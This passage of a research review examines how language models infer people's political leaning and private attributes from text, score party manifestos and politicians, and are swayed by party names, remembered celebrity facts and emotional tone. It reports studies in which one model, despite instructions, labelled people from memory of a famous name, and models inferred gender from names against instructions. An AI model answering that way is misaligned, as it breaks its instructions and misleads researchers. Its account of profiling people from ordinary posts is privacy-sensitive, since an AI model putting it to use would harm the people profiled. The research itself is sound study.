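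If GPT-4o were right about 58% of a person's texts and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 texts would be right about 77% of the time. The actual score was 0.613. Llama's majority vote was no better than guessing, although its few most confident answers reached 0.745. Most texts apparently contain no clue, and a model may keep guessing the same party on those, so adding more of them does not help.

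### An earlier test with stricter filtering

Four years earlier, Kurnaz and Hale (2022), in *Top Gear or Black Mirror*, had tried to infer political leaning from non-political tweets without a language model. Their ground truth came from voting-advice applications, online quizzes that compare a person's policy answers with the parties' positions. Many people shared their results on Twitter during the British elections of 2015 and 2017. Kurnaz and Hale labelled people right-leaning if they matched the Conservatives more closely than Labour, and left-leaning if they matched Labour more closely. These labels measure agreement on policy rather than vote or party identity.

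The final sample had 1,760 people, of whom 1,396 leaned left and 364 leaned right. The researchers trained and tested on all the right-leaning people and an equal number of left-leaning ones. To remove politics, they dropped every tweet that contained any of 433 political terms, a list they built starting from words that were much more frequent during elections than at other times. They then reduced each person's remaining tweets to a mixture of 150 topics and trained several classifiers on the mixtures.

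The best classifier had an F1 of 0.70 on non-political tweets, compared with 0.81 on political ones. The 0.70 appears to be the F1 for one class alone, and on a balanced sample, always guessing that class would give an F1 of 0.67. But the classifier's precision (0.81) and recall (0.67) indicate that it did better than guessing, classifying at least seven in ten people correctly.

About eight of the 150 topics were still political, including Brexit and Scottish independence. Kurnaz and Hale argue that these cannot explain the result, because the best classifier trained on political tweets did no better than chance on the non-political ones. This shows that political vocabulary was of little use there, though removing the eight topics and retraining would be a more direct check. The differences between left and right were small on any single topic. Gardening leaned left and Premier League football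 leaned right, but for most topics the margin of error included zero.

Kurnaz and Hale also tested letting a classifier decline to answer when its confidence was low. Unlike the language models' confidence, the classifier's was a calculated probability. When the classifier had to answer for everyone, its F1 in this part of the analysis was 0.77. Requiring a probability of at least 0.51 raised F1 to 0.90 but left 56% of people "unknown", which means the classifier was close to undecided about most people. Requiring 0.62 gave a perfect score but left 97% unknown. The test group had only about 146 people, so the perfect score is based on four or five of them.

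### Human readers

The only human comparison Lee and colleagues offer is a check on their Reddit labels. Five researchers classified each of 50 commenters from a single upvoted comment and the title of the post it appeared under. Individually, they were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right for 92% of the commenters.

These figures are higher than any of GPT-4o's scores on general texts, but they do not show that people are better at the task. The readers saw comments from the partisan forums, while the models saw only writing from elsewhere. The closest figure for GPT-4o is 0.776, on single texts from Reddit's other political forums. Nobody asked human readers to guess a party from comments about cooking or baseball, so the study cannot show whether a model does that better than a stranger. With 50 cases, the true rate behind the 92% could be anywhere from about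 81% to 97%. The majority's four misses may include people whose label was wrong, and wrong labels would lower the models' scores too.

### Whom the results describe

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to the wider public, because everyone in the study had made their politics visible somewhere. GPT-4o was about equally accurate for Reddit users with high and low average scores in the partisan forums, so the result does not depend on the most popular commenters. But even the least popular had chosen to comment there. Neither the Debate.org sample nor the Reddit sample represents people like the politically modest Twitter users of 2013, for whom accuracy was much lower.

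The model had to choose between two parties even for a text about a car repair, and a person whose highest confidence score on any text was 2 still received a label. Lee and colleagues do not report how accuracy would change if the model declined to judge such people, although they could easily have measured this with their confidence scores.

Other work suggests that many people would get no label if the model could abstain. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) inferred the politics of Twitter users with two small open models and a rule based on agreement between them. The models had the users' profile descriptions as well as sample posts, but 36.6% of the pool still came out as "unknown". Only 2.2% came out as centre-left or centre-right, which looks low beside the third of Americans who call themselves moderate. Nobody checked the labels against the users' own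 answers, so the figures don't measure how often the labels were right.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks. They asked about 90 questions each on average, mostly on things like coursework, health and travel. Two models then described each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The remaining cases are not all mistakes, because the models could decline to answer and did so far more often about politics than about personality. The sample is small, but the two models differed enough on the same conversations to suggest that results for one model may not hold for another.

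Lee and colleagues tested two models from mid-2024, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026. A newer model might pick up more clues in non-political writing, but it might also refuse the task. Cerina kept using an older version of GPT-4o for election polling because newer versions too often declined to infer people's characteristics. No published study seems to have repeated the Debate.org and Reddit tests with a 2026 model.

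Debate.org was public for years, so GPT-4o's training data may include some of the debates, and perhaps the profiles that list each debater's party. Lee and colleagues could not rule out that something other than the texts influenced the answers. The Reddit results are less likely to have this problem because they use people's latest comments as of September 2024, and Cerina reports that training of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o ended in October 2023.

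The results also provide little evidence about other countries. The debates and comments are in English, the parties are American, and a word like "Tesla" may not indicate party alignment elsewhere. The evidence on people outside the United States comes from Kurnaz and Hale, whose British evidence predates chatbots, and from Alizadeh and colleagues, whose test used a survey in which 43% of participants lived in Britain but did not isolate writing.

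### Other private attributes

Models can try to infer party from ordinary posts, but researchers have studied the inference of age, sex, income and location more closely. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of how language models infer personal attributes from text, found that they could do so on a scale that had not been possible before. Anonymisation software did not prevent this, because removing names and places leaves indirect clues.

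*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured where those clues are. It used GPT-4o to infer the age and sex of 208 real Reddit users from 93,591 comments, after removing comments in which people stated their age or sex outright, and recorded which posts each inference relied on. It was right about age for 81% of users and about sex for 88.5%, and for a typical user it cited only about 3% of the posts. Given just the cited posts, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. The 7.5% is far below what guessing someone's sex would achieve, so the model must often have given no usable answer. Removing the cited posts also reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. The word averages for party have not had this kind of deletion test.

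This fits the Reddit results for party, where two or three texts out of 21 provided most of the evidence. Voting may not be the best way to combine texts, because the model judges each text separately and cannot connect a hint in one with a hint in another. When Khan and colleagues compared methods on users that every method could handle, putting a person's whole history into a single prompt was right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for their own system. The single prompt failed for a few other users whose histories were too long. Lee and colleagues did not try a single prompt for party, so their scores may understate what GPT-4o could have inferred.

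It is hard to estimate how often private facts can be inferred only by combining several posts. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test with 50 invented social media users, and 63% of the private facts exposed in it are of this kind. But they planned the clues and placed them in the posts, so the figure describes their test and not real accounts. A system that formed guesses and checked them against other posts scored 0.55 on a scale that gives more credit for precise and sensitive facts, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative. Its largest gains were on the facts that needed several posts.

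Language models may also be able to infer the party of people who never post about politics, or never post at all. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen (2025) used them to infer the party preference of 891 Facebook users from the more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown them. The models did better than estimates based on census data and at least as well as human judges, at less than a hundredth of the cost.

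## Party programmes and politicians: agreement with experts, and knowledge from outside the text

Language models have had their best results on the writing of political parties and professional politicians. Political scientists have placed parties on policy scales for decades, so researchers can check a model's scores against expert opinion, and on some issues the two agree about as closely as experts agree with one another. But the models' training data also contains a lot about these parties and politicians. A model's accuracy on a famous author may therefore come partly from memory, which would not help with an ordinary person's writing.

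### Scoring 235 party manifestos

Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to score 235 manifestos in 21 languages from 35 elections between 1989 and 2019. The scores covered six issues: taxes and public spending, social questions such as abortion, immigration, European integration, the environment, and decentralisation (giving power to regions). The *American Journal of Political Science* published the article, *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, in March 2026.

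Some manifestos run to more than 150 pages and mention an issue in only a sentence or two. Scoring the full document directly gave much worse results, so the researchers split the work into two steps. Each of three models first read a manifesto in its original language and wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words about one issue. Each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, using a written description of what each number meant, or answered "NA" if a summary stated no clear position. This gave up to nine scores for each party and issue. The researchers repeated the scoring with three worked examples in the prompt and averaged all the scores, up to 18 in total.

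The benchmark was a series of surveys in which experts on a country rate its parties. Typically 12 to 16 experts rate each party, and the average of their ratings is the ground truth. The experts draw on everything they know about a party, including how it behaves in office, and the surveys do not refer them to its manifesto.

The table shows the correlation between the models' scores and the expert averages, in the original run and in a rerun three months later. The article's headline figures match the rerun. The table also shows how well two random halves of an expert panel agreed with each other, and what share of the model scores was missing because the answer was "NA".

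| Issue | Original run | Rerun | Two halves of an expert panel | Missing scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Social questions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 28% |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 31% |
| European integration | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 8% |
| Environment | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6% |
| Decentralisation | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 11% |

Benoit and colleagues treat the agreement between two halves of an expert panel as the most a model could achieve. This limit is too low, because they compared the models with the whole panel, whose average is less noisy than that of half a panel. On taxes and spending, the two halves correlate at 0.88. If the experts' mistakes are independent, the reliability of the whole panel is 2 × 0.88 / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 0.94, and a perfect measure would correlate with its average at √0.94 ≈ 0.97. The models' correlation of 0.87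 is strong but leaves room for improvement.

In the heading of a summary for the journal's website, Benoit and colleagues claim that models locate parties' positions better than experts. Their test cannot show this, because it uses the experts' average as the right answer. Lower cost is a stronger reason to use models in place of expert surveys. The whole analysis took three days and cost about $1,100, compared with an estimated $525,000 for the expert surveys. Three open models that anyone can download gave nearly the same results, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the original scores on every issue except decentralisation.

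### Positions that parties leave out

Decentralisation was the exception because almost every manifesto supports it. Experts placed parties across the whole scale, but human coders who labelled the same manifestos sentence by sentence also found almost no statements against decentralisation. The models seem to have scored what the parties wrote, while the experts knew about positions the parties preferred not to publish.

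Benoit and colleagues also use this result as evidence that the models were not repeating expert ratings from their training data, since they should then have done as well on decentralisation as on immigration. This is a good argument against wholesale copying, but a weaker one against a mixture of reading and memory, because a party's manifesto and its reputation suggest the same position on most issues.

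Corti and Siraj (2026) found a similar gap in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, in which three models scored every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. The models ranked the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey much as the experts did, with rank correlations of 0.82 on environmental protection and 0.86 on climate change. But on a scale from 0 to 5, the models placed parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on the environment and 0.83 points greener on climate.

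Both results can be true because adding the same error to every party's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Corti and Siraj attribute most of the gap to the difference between what parties promise and what they do. Some of it must come from the models, since they gave different scores after reading the same sentences. On the environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated parties 0.48 points greener than the experts did, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated them 0.87 points greener. A constant error does little harm when ranking parties, but it does more when labelling one person, because it can get a moderate labelled as belonging to one side.

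### Abstaining when the text gives no answer

An "NA" can mean that the manifesto takes no position or that the model failed to find it. Benoit and colleagues got far more "NA" answers when they skipped the summaries, which means that in many of those cases the model must have missed a sentence in a long document.

The three models also differed in how often they abstained. Scores were missing in 21% of cases when Claude had written the summary, 16% for Gemini and 9% for GPT-4o. When a manifesto did not mention an issue, GPT-4o's summaries tended to note this and then suggest a position based on the manifesto's general ideology, while the other two models' summaries usually just noted the gap. Human experts also abstain: of 58 specialists on British politics, at least 54 rated the Conservatives on every issue, but only 29 gave Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, a position on immigration.

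In Corti and Siraj's test, GPT-4o abstained most. It classed only 4% of 23,932 sentences as relevant to the environment or climate, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. GPT-4o was scoring single sentences in this test, whereas in the other study it was summarising whole documents. How often a model abstains therefore depends on the task, and a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

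An abstention must not be recorded as a middle score on a numerical scale, just as it must not be recorded as a "neutral" label. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) uses nine models to place political actors in the Middle East and North Africa. It leaves the pan-Arabism score blank for Jewish-Israeli parties, because a zero would place them at the centre on a question that does not concern them.

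### Politicians scored against their votes

Early tests of language models on politicians used tweets. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) reported that GPT-4 beat two political scientists and a group of paid online workers at guessing the party of American senators from tweets they posted before the 2020 election. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, asked models to place 899 tweets by members of Congress on a left-right scale. The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with the average ratings of human readers. Averaging the scores of 100 tweets per senator gave positions that closely matched how the senators voted.

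Votes are a useful benchmark because they record what a politician did and do not depend on a reader's impression. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) used them to test models on 225 members of the Swiss National Council, the lower house of parliament, who served between 2015 and 2019. A statistical model used a random sample of 1,000 votes to place the members on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), with those who voted alike close together.

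The basic prompt gave a member's name, party and parliamentary group, but nothing the member had said or written. It told the model not to rely only on the party label. Other versions added information from a parliamentary database. The table shows the average error in points on the scale. GPT-5's results are from prompts that included three examples of members and their scores.

| Method | Average error |
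|---|---|
| Give everyone the overall average | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 with name, party and group | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 with a summary of the member's speeches added | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 with a summary of committees and other affiliations added | 0.58 |
| Give everyone their party's average | 0.30 |

The party averages come from the same votes the models were asked to predict, so this baseline used information that GPT-5 lacked. Still, it shows how much of a Swiss politician's position follows from party alone. GPT-5 tried to tell members of the same party apart, but this did not make up for its errors in placing the parties. Adding the speeches made almost no difference. However, the study cannot show how well GPT-5 would have done from the speeches alone, because every prompt also included the member's name and party.

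The models were least accurate on the Social Democrats, whom they placed too far to the right. One member whose votes gave a score of 9.0 got 6.5 from GPT-5 and 7.1 from the version with added affiliations. Yuan and colleagues do not know why, though they note that models tend to give moderate scores to people on the far left of the scale. By contrast, the models placed the Greens too far to the left. The Greens have a reputation for being to the left of the Social Democrats, and GPT-5 had little other information about them, but in those years they often voted closer to the centre to build alliances.

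### Scores from a name alone

Models can reproduce some expert opinions without reading any text. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) gave three open models the names of two American federal agencies at a time and asked which one people perceive as more liberal, covering all 7,503 pairs of 123 agencies. Wu converted the answers into one score per agency with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one agency being chosen over another depends only on the difference between their scores. The scores correlated at 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90 with the results of a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives.

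Wu wanted a substitute for surveys that researchers can no longer run. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration initiative, laid off large numbers of federal employees. Experts asked afterwards which agencies seemed liberal would already know which ones had lost staff, whereas the models Wu used came out before the layoffs began. Wu recommends the method only when there is good reason to think the measured quantity matters, and when experts could have answered the question before the event but cannot now. One objection is that the models could be partly repeating the older survey, because that survey, or writing about it, may be in their training data.

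If a model can reach 0.90 from a name alone, a similar figure from a name and a text together does not prove that the text contributed much. Benoit and colleagues tried to rule out reliance on names by removing party names from the summaries and having GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones. However, the models that wrote the summaries had read the full manifestos, party names included, and GPT-4o's summaries sometimes supplied positions that the manifesto did not state. Anything the models added from memory would still be in the summaries after the names were removed.

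Corti and Siraj put the party's name above every batch of sentences and told the models not to use it. They plan to repeat the test without the name. Other researchers have attached the wrong party's name to a text to see how much a model's answer changes.

Agreement between models does not show that their scores are correct either, because models with similar training data can share a mistaken impression. Gara's nine models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. The first version of the paper had accidentally attached 154 of one model's 961 ratings to the wrong parties, and correcting this raised alpha by only 0.01. In a small pilot, Gara had a model rescore the parties from cited documents. This changed its scores more than switching to a different model did, so the original scores must have rested partly on something other than those documents.

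### What makes these texts easier

Like the politicians' tweets from 2013, manifestos have professional authors, state positions openly and use party vocabulary. These features make stance easier to infer than in ordinary writing, even when a model can't draw on memory. A manifesto is also far longer than most people's political writing, so misreading one sentence has little effect.

Placing a party roughly where experts place it is also less demanding than deciding which party a stranger supports. A party has published its programme, and the average of expert ratings can reveal a mistake in placing it, but there is no panel of experts on the stranger to provide such a check.

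### When the text is silent

A model's memory matters most when the text gives it little to base an answer on. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether models fill such gaps with remembered information about a famous name.

Wang and Song took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people between October 2025 and October 2026 and dropped five that were not about individuals. They matched each of the remaining 995 names with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the original by a single edit, and an invented name that matched the person's region and gender. They then inserted all these names into the same short texts about an ordinary person, so any difference between the answers had to come from the name.

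Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant facts and mentioned only that the person had joined a choir and practised every evening. The models had to label the person's occupation, age group, country of residence and gender. The prompt told them to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" otherwise.

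Wang and Song tested three recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, in late October 2026. In a separate check, the models recognised between 93% and 99% of the famous names. Yet when the text contradicted what they remembered, they followed the text and never gave the remembered answer.

When the text gave no information about occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" every time. GPT-5.6 Luna often did not. When the text used a celebrity's name, it gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time, the real age group 14.9% of the time and the real country 6.8% of the time. It never gave these answers when the name was invented. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment from a text that mentioned only that she liked long walks and grew vegetables. Sharing only a first name or a surname with a celebrity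 had no effect.

The habit was strongest for people continuously in the public eye, at 30.7 points for occupation, compared with 7.3 for those with a single month of attention. It was also stronger for musicians (26.5 points) and politicians (23.6) than for film and television stars (13.9).

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the difference for occupation from 17.0 to 29.3 points, and warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project raised it to 25.7. The warning made the model abstain less, though a researcher might add one to make a model more careful.

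### Correct labels and supported labels

GPT-5.6 Luna gave famous names 359 labels for occupation, age and country in texts that contained no evidence for those labels, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would therefore have made the model look almost perfect.

Wang and Song distinguish between a label that is factually correct and one that the text supports. The two usually coincide, but either can occur without the other. A text about a plumber called Sheryl Crow supports the label "plumber", although the singer is not a plumber. A text about vegetables does not support the label "entertainer" for the singer, although she is one. Annotators are supposed to measure the content of the text, and only the supported label does that.

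Their study did not test political views, and they list ideology among the attributes that researchers still have to examine. So it is not known whether GPT-5.6 Luna would assign a remembered party to a politician whose text has no political content. If it did, measuring its accuracy on politicians would not reveal the problem. Suppose a Republican senator posts a photograph of a county fair and a model answers "Republican" because it recognises the senator. The answer would be scored as correct, but the model could not rely on memory for a stranger who posted the same photograph, so its accuracy on senators would overstate its accuracy on strangers.

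Using outside knowledge is legitimate when it helps interpret the text. Annotators of the Univision tweets, for example, needed to know about the dispute with Trump to understand them. Knowing how a writer votes could instead let them assign a stance without interpreting the text.

The results for invented names offer some reassurance about ordinary people, since all three models did not guess the person's occupation, age or country. But the prompt explicitly offered "cannot determine" as an answer, and the test of party alignment by Lee and colleagues did not. The models did, however, often infer gender from the name alone, even though the instructions told them not to.

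### Two remedies and their limits

Wang and Song tried two ways of stopping the model from using its memory. One added a reminder to the prompt that the person might share a name with a public figure, was not that figure, and should be labelled only from the text. The other, name masking, replaced every name with a placeholder. With either method, the model gave no occupations, ages or countries from memory, and its accuracy on these attributes stayed at 99% or higher when the text stated them.

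The reminder also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% when pronouns in the text made a person's gender clear, partly because the model abstained more often. Masking the name raised accuracy to 100%, since the name could no longer distract the model. Researchers can also run every text with and without the name and compare the answers, which doubles the number of runs but shows where the name made a difference.

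Masking a speaker's identity is harder in real political writing than in two-sentence texts about choirs, because names are only one clue to who is speaking. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tested how models judge international conflicts, replaced the names of the two countries in each case with placeholders. GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in about 45% of cases. Also replacing leaders, capitals and other telling details reduced this to about 10%. A senator's tweets likewise contain clues such as a home state, committee work and familiar slogans, and removing them all would also remove much of the political content the model is supposed to read.

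## Manifesto sentences with changed party names

A party name attached to a text is called a party cue. Changing only that name shows how much it affects the way a model labels the text. *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) did this with 200 sentences on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. People had already taken the same test.

### The experiment on people and its repeat

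The political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer designed the original experiment, published in 2018. They took sentences from manifestos written between 1986 and 2013 and removed party labels, gender-sensitive language and references to neighbouring sentences. They made five versions of each sentence. One named no party, and the others attributed the sentence to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the People's Party or the Freedom Party. In the Green version, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" began "We Greens stand for".

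Ten human coders each read all 200 sentences, with the version of each sentence chosen at random. They decided whether each sentence took a positive or negative stance on immigration and multiculturalism, or was neutral or unclear. The instructions gave examples, such as accepting refugees (positive) and demanding less immigration (negative).

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same sentences and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI and to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta. Each model could label all 1,000 versions because it started a new conversation for each sentence and so, unlike a person, would not recognise one it had already read in another version. The researchers repeated this ten times and used each model's most common answer.

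The table shows how each party name changed the share of each label, in percentage points, compared with the same sentences without a name.

| Party named | "Positive" | "Neutral" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | about −2 | about 0 | about +2 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

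(The People's Party row is calculated here from the article's regression results, and the Freedom Party's "neutral" figure from its other two.)

The People's Party's name had a small effect, which was statistically significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between individual sentences. The other three names had clear effects. Comparing the parties using these labels would make the Greens sound positive about 30 points more often than the Freedom Party, although the sentences were otherwise identical.

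### How people reacted

The human coders rated sentences more positively when they carried the name of the Greens, at one extreme, and more negatively when they carried the name of the Freedom Party, at the other. The names of the two centrist parties made no measurable difference.

The models also reacted more strongly than people did. The 2024 preprint of the article, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers), analysed people and models with the same kind of regression. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 for models. The published version leaves out this comparison but reports the same main results.

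The 45.6 points are higher than the 13.9 in the table because they apply to a sentence of average wording, which the regression predicts the models would call neutral about three times in four without a party name. The 13.9 is an average over all 200 sentences, including those so clear that a party name could hardly change the label. A party name therefore matters most when the sentence is vague. Part of the gap between models and people may also come from the models' consistency, because in this kind of regression the same influence looks larger when a coder's answers vary less at random.

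GPT-4o changed 18% of the sentences it had labeled neutral without a party name to positive when the Social Democrats' name was added, and it changed none to negative. The human labels changed about equally often in both directions, as random disagreement between coders would produce. Adding the Freedom Party's name to a sentence that already sounded negative made all four models label it negative almost every time, while people did so 80% of the time.

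GPT-4o's agreement with people also depended on the party. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for sentences with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. GPT-4o called sentences with the Freedom Party's name negative 24.9 points more often than people did. The name does not explain the whole gap, since the OpenAI models were also more negative than people when no party was named.

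The Llama models' agreement with people varied little between parties. But no model's average alpha exceeded 0.56, which is below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The human comparison is also limited, because each of the ten coders read only one version of each sentence, leaving about two readers per version. The Llama models gave nearly identical labels on all ten runs, so checking that repeated prompts give the same answer would not have revealed the low agreement with people.

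### Instructions to ignore the party

The published version adds three tests. In one, the researchers told the models to ignore the party. The names still changed the labels, and the Greens' and Social Democrats' names had a slightly larger effect than before. Asking the models to answer as an average or poorly informed citizen did not help either.

By contrast, Wang and Song found that a reminder stopped GPT-5.6 Luna from using what it remembered about celebrities. The difference may come from the newer model or from the task. A celebrity's occupation is irrelevant to a stranger with the same name, whereas a party's reputation on immigration does help to interpret what it writes. The four models in the Austrian test are all old, and newer ones may follow the instruction better. Still, researchers who rely on such an instruction have to check whether it works.

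Another test raised the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their answers are. The labels varied more from run to run, but the party names generally shifted them in the same directions as before.

The remaining test used 200 sentences from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects. The models did not systematically treat the parties differently. GPT-3.5 became more negative when a sentence named any party, and GPT-4o became less negative. This suggests that the choice of party affects the label when that party has a well-known position on the subject. Such subjects, including immigration, are often the ones on which people most want to know someone's stance.

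### Is using the name a mistake?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers call the effect a bias, but they argue that using a party name is "not necessarily problematic". One of their examples is the sentence "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." The Greens would probably mean helping immigrants, while the Freedom Party would probably mean keeping them out. A reader who ignored the name would understand the sentence less well. Burnham's definition of stance detection assumes a reader who knows the context, so it would allow this use of the name.

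If a model relies on a party's reputation, what it has learned about the party has to be right, and researchers cannot easily find out what it has learned or whether the next version will have learned the same things. The labels also become useless for some questions. If the Freedom Party softened its position, the labels would be slow to reflect the change. If researchers wanted to know whether two parties write differently about immigration, the model's associations with each party could produce a difference in the labels.

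Whether a model should use the party name therefore depends on what the label is for. If the label is meant to show which position a sentence expresses, identical sentences should get identical labels, except where the name resolves a real ambiguity. The model should use the name when the label is meant to show what the party stands for, and in that case it may not need the sentence.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, show how easy it is to confuse these aims in a test. They asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to classify news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, and varied what the models saw. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy without worked examples.

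| What GPT-4o saw | AllSides articles | Ad Fontes articles | YouTube videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 50% | 69% | 64% |
| Source | 88% | 80% | 63% |
| Title and source | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Title, source and description | 72% | 86% | 71% |

(AllSides and Ad Fontes are organisations that rate the political slant of news. The source is the news outlet or the YouTube channel.)

On the AllSides articles, GPT-4o did best when it was given only the publisher's name. The expert ratings must follow the outlet closely, and GPT-4o can draw on the reputations of well-known outlets. The 88% is therefore not evidence that it can identify slant from an article's text. The source helped less with YouTube videos, probably because many of the channels were not in GPT-4o's training data.

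Haroon and colleagues also tested videos from news channels that were not about politics, labeling each video by the politics of the people who shared it on Twitter. When GPT-4o was given the channel, it correctly identified 58% of the liberal videos, up from 34%, and 88% of the conservative ones, up from 68%. But it also called 14% of the neutral videos liberal, up from 5%. This is mostly an improvement if the aim is to learn who watches a video, but not if the aim is to learn whether the video takes a side, because GPT-4o was giving political labels to videos with no politics in them.

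The same happened with political headlines that did not take a side. GPT-4o labeled a headline about Trump's weakened position neutral without a source, but liberal when told it came from CNN. Its label for a headline about a transgender psychologist changed to conservative when the source was given as Newsmax, a conservative outlet. In other cases, adding the source corrected a mistake. GPT-4o labeled a Newsmax video about a bill to bar Trump from office liberal without the source, but conservative with it, which matched the video's content.

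Information about an ordinary writer can help in the same way. *Read Between the Lines* (2025) cites an experiment by Sucu and colleagues in which adding context about the user to the prompt improved stance accuracy on a political forum by 17.5% to 38.5%. However, people do not agree with their party on everything. If a model knows that a woman is a registered Republican, it will probably read her ambiguous comment about abortion as opposition, which is right for most Republicans. If she supports abortion rights, the model will replace her view with her party's. These errors fall mostly on people who disagree with their party, a pattern that cannot be seen in the average accuracy.

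### Emotional tone and the target's identity

Like party names, sentiment can mislead a model. Sentiment and stance often coincide, so a model can do fairly well by treating cheerful texts as support and angry ones as opposition, but it will then misread texts like the tweet celebrating Trump's departure from the White House.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, looked for this pattern in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. They sorted three collections of labelled texts, including Mohammad and colleagues' tweets, into positive, neutral and negative tone, then calculated each model's recall for each stance within each group. Both models tended to answer "support" for positive texts and "against" for negative ones, even when this was wrong.

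They measure the bias as the standard deviation of the recalls. If a model finds 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents, the average is 70% and each recall is 20 points away from it, so the bias is 20. A model that finds every stance equally often scores 0. Averaged over the three tones, GPT-3.5 scored 27 on the tweets from 2016 and Llama 2 scored 18. On tweets about Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, both scored between 23 and 24.

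Some of this may not be bias. A cheerful tweet that opposes its target may be hard for anyone to understand, because the writer is being sarcastic or praising someone else. Li and colleagues did not measure how often people misread the same texts.

When the prompt warned the models that emotional tone was a misleading clue, the measure got worse in four of six tests. Li and colleagues got better results by training a small separate program to correct the models' answers. Its training data included texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten to change the tone but keep the stance, and others rewritten to reverse the stance. Compared with prompts that contained worked examples, the program reduced the measure on the 2016 tweets from 18 to 11 for GPT-3.5 and from 28 to 10 for Llama 2. Macro F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.68 to 0.74 for Llama 2. But training the program requires labelled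 texts, which prompting alone does not.

Both models also leaned towards different answers for different targets, such as Trump, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. With instructions alone, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.73 on tweets about Clinton and 0.25 on tweets about atheism. Part of this gap may come from the tweets themselves, since many of those labelled as opposing atheism are prayers that never mention it. Adding worked examples, which showed GPT-3.5 how the labels were used, raised its atheism score to 0.65. Telling it to set aside its own attitude to the target barely changed the results.

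More accurate models may still have such habits. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared the labels that AllSides experts and three models gave to 1,265 news articles. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a version of it with extra training on articles the experts had labelled, and Llama 3.3 70B. Chatterjee then estimated how much the tone towards a group of topics affected each label, on a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2.

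The extra training raised GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 from 0.50 to 0.72, the best result of the three. But tone had a significant effect on the trained version's answers in three groups of topics, more groups than for any other annotator. A more positive tone moved its answers to the left on social issues and foreign affairs, and to the right on Trump's presidency. Tone had no significant effect on the experts' labels. Chatterjee suggests that the model had learned a shortcut from the training labels that cannot be detected from F1.

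The evidence for this is weak. The average effects are tiny, at most about 0.02 on the scale. In the 335 articles that discussed foreign affairs, a moderate change in tone shifted the trained model's answers by 0.11, about a tenth of the distance from centre to left. Chatterjee tested nine groups of topics for each of four annotators and found four significant results, but 36 tests at the usual threshold would produce about two by chance. The expert labels may also contain an effect that 1,265 articles are too few to detect. Llama measured the tone, and nobody checked its measurements against human readings.

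### A model's own political lean

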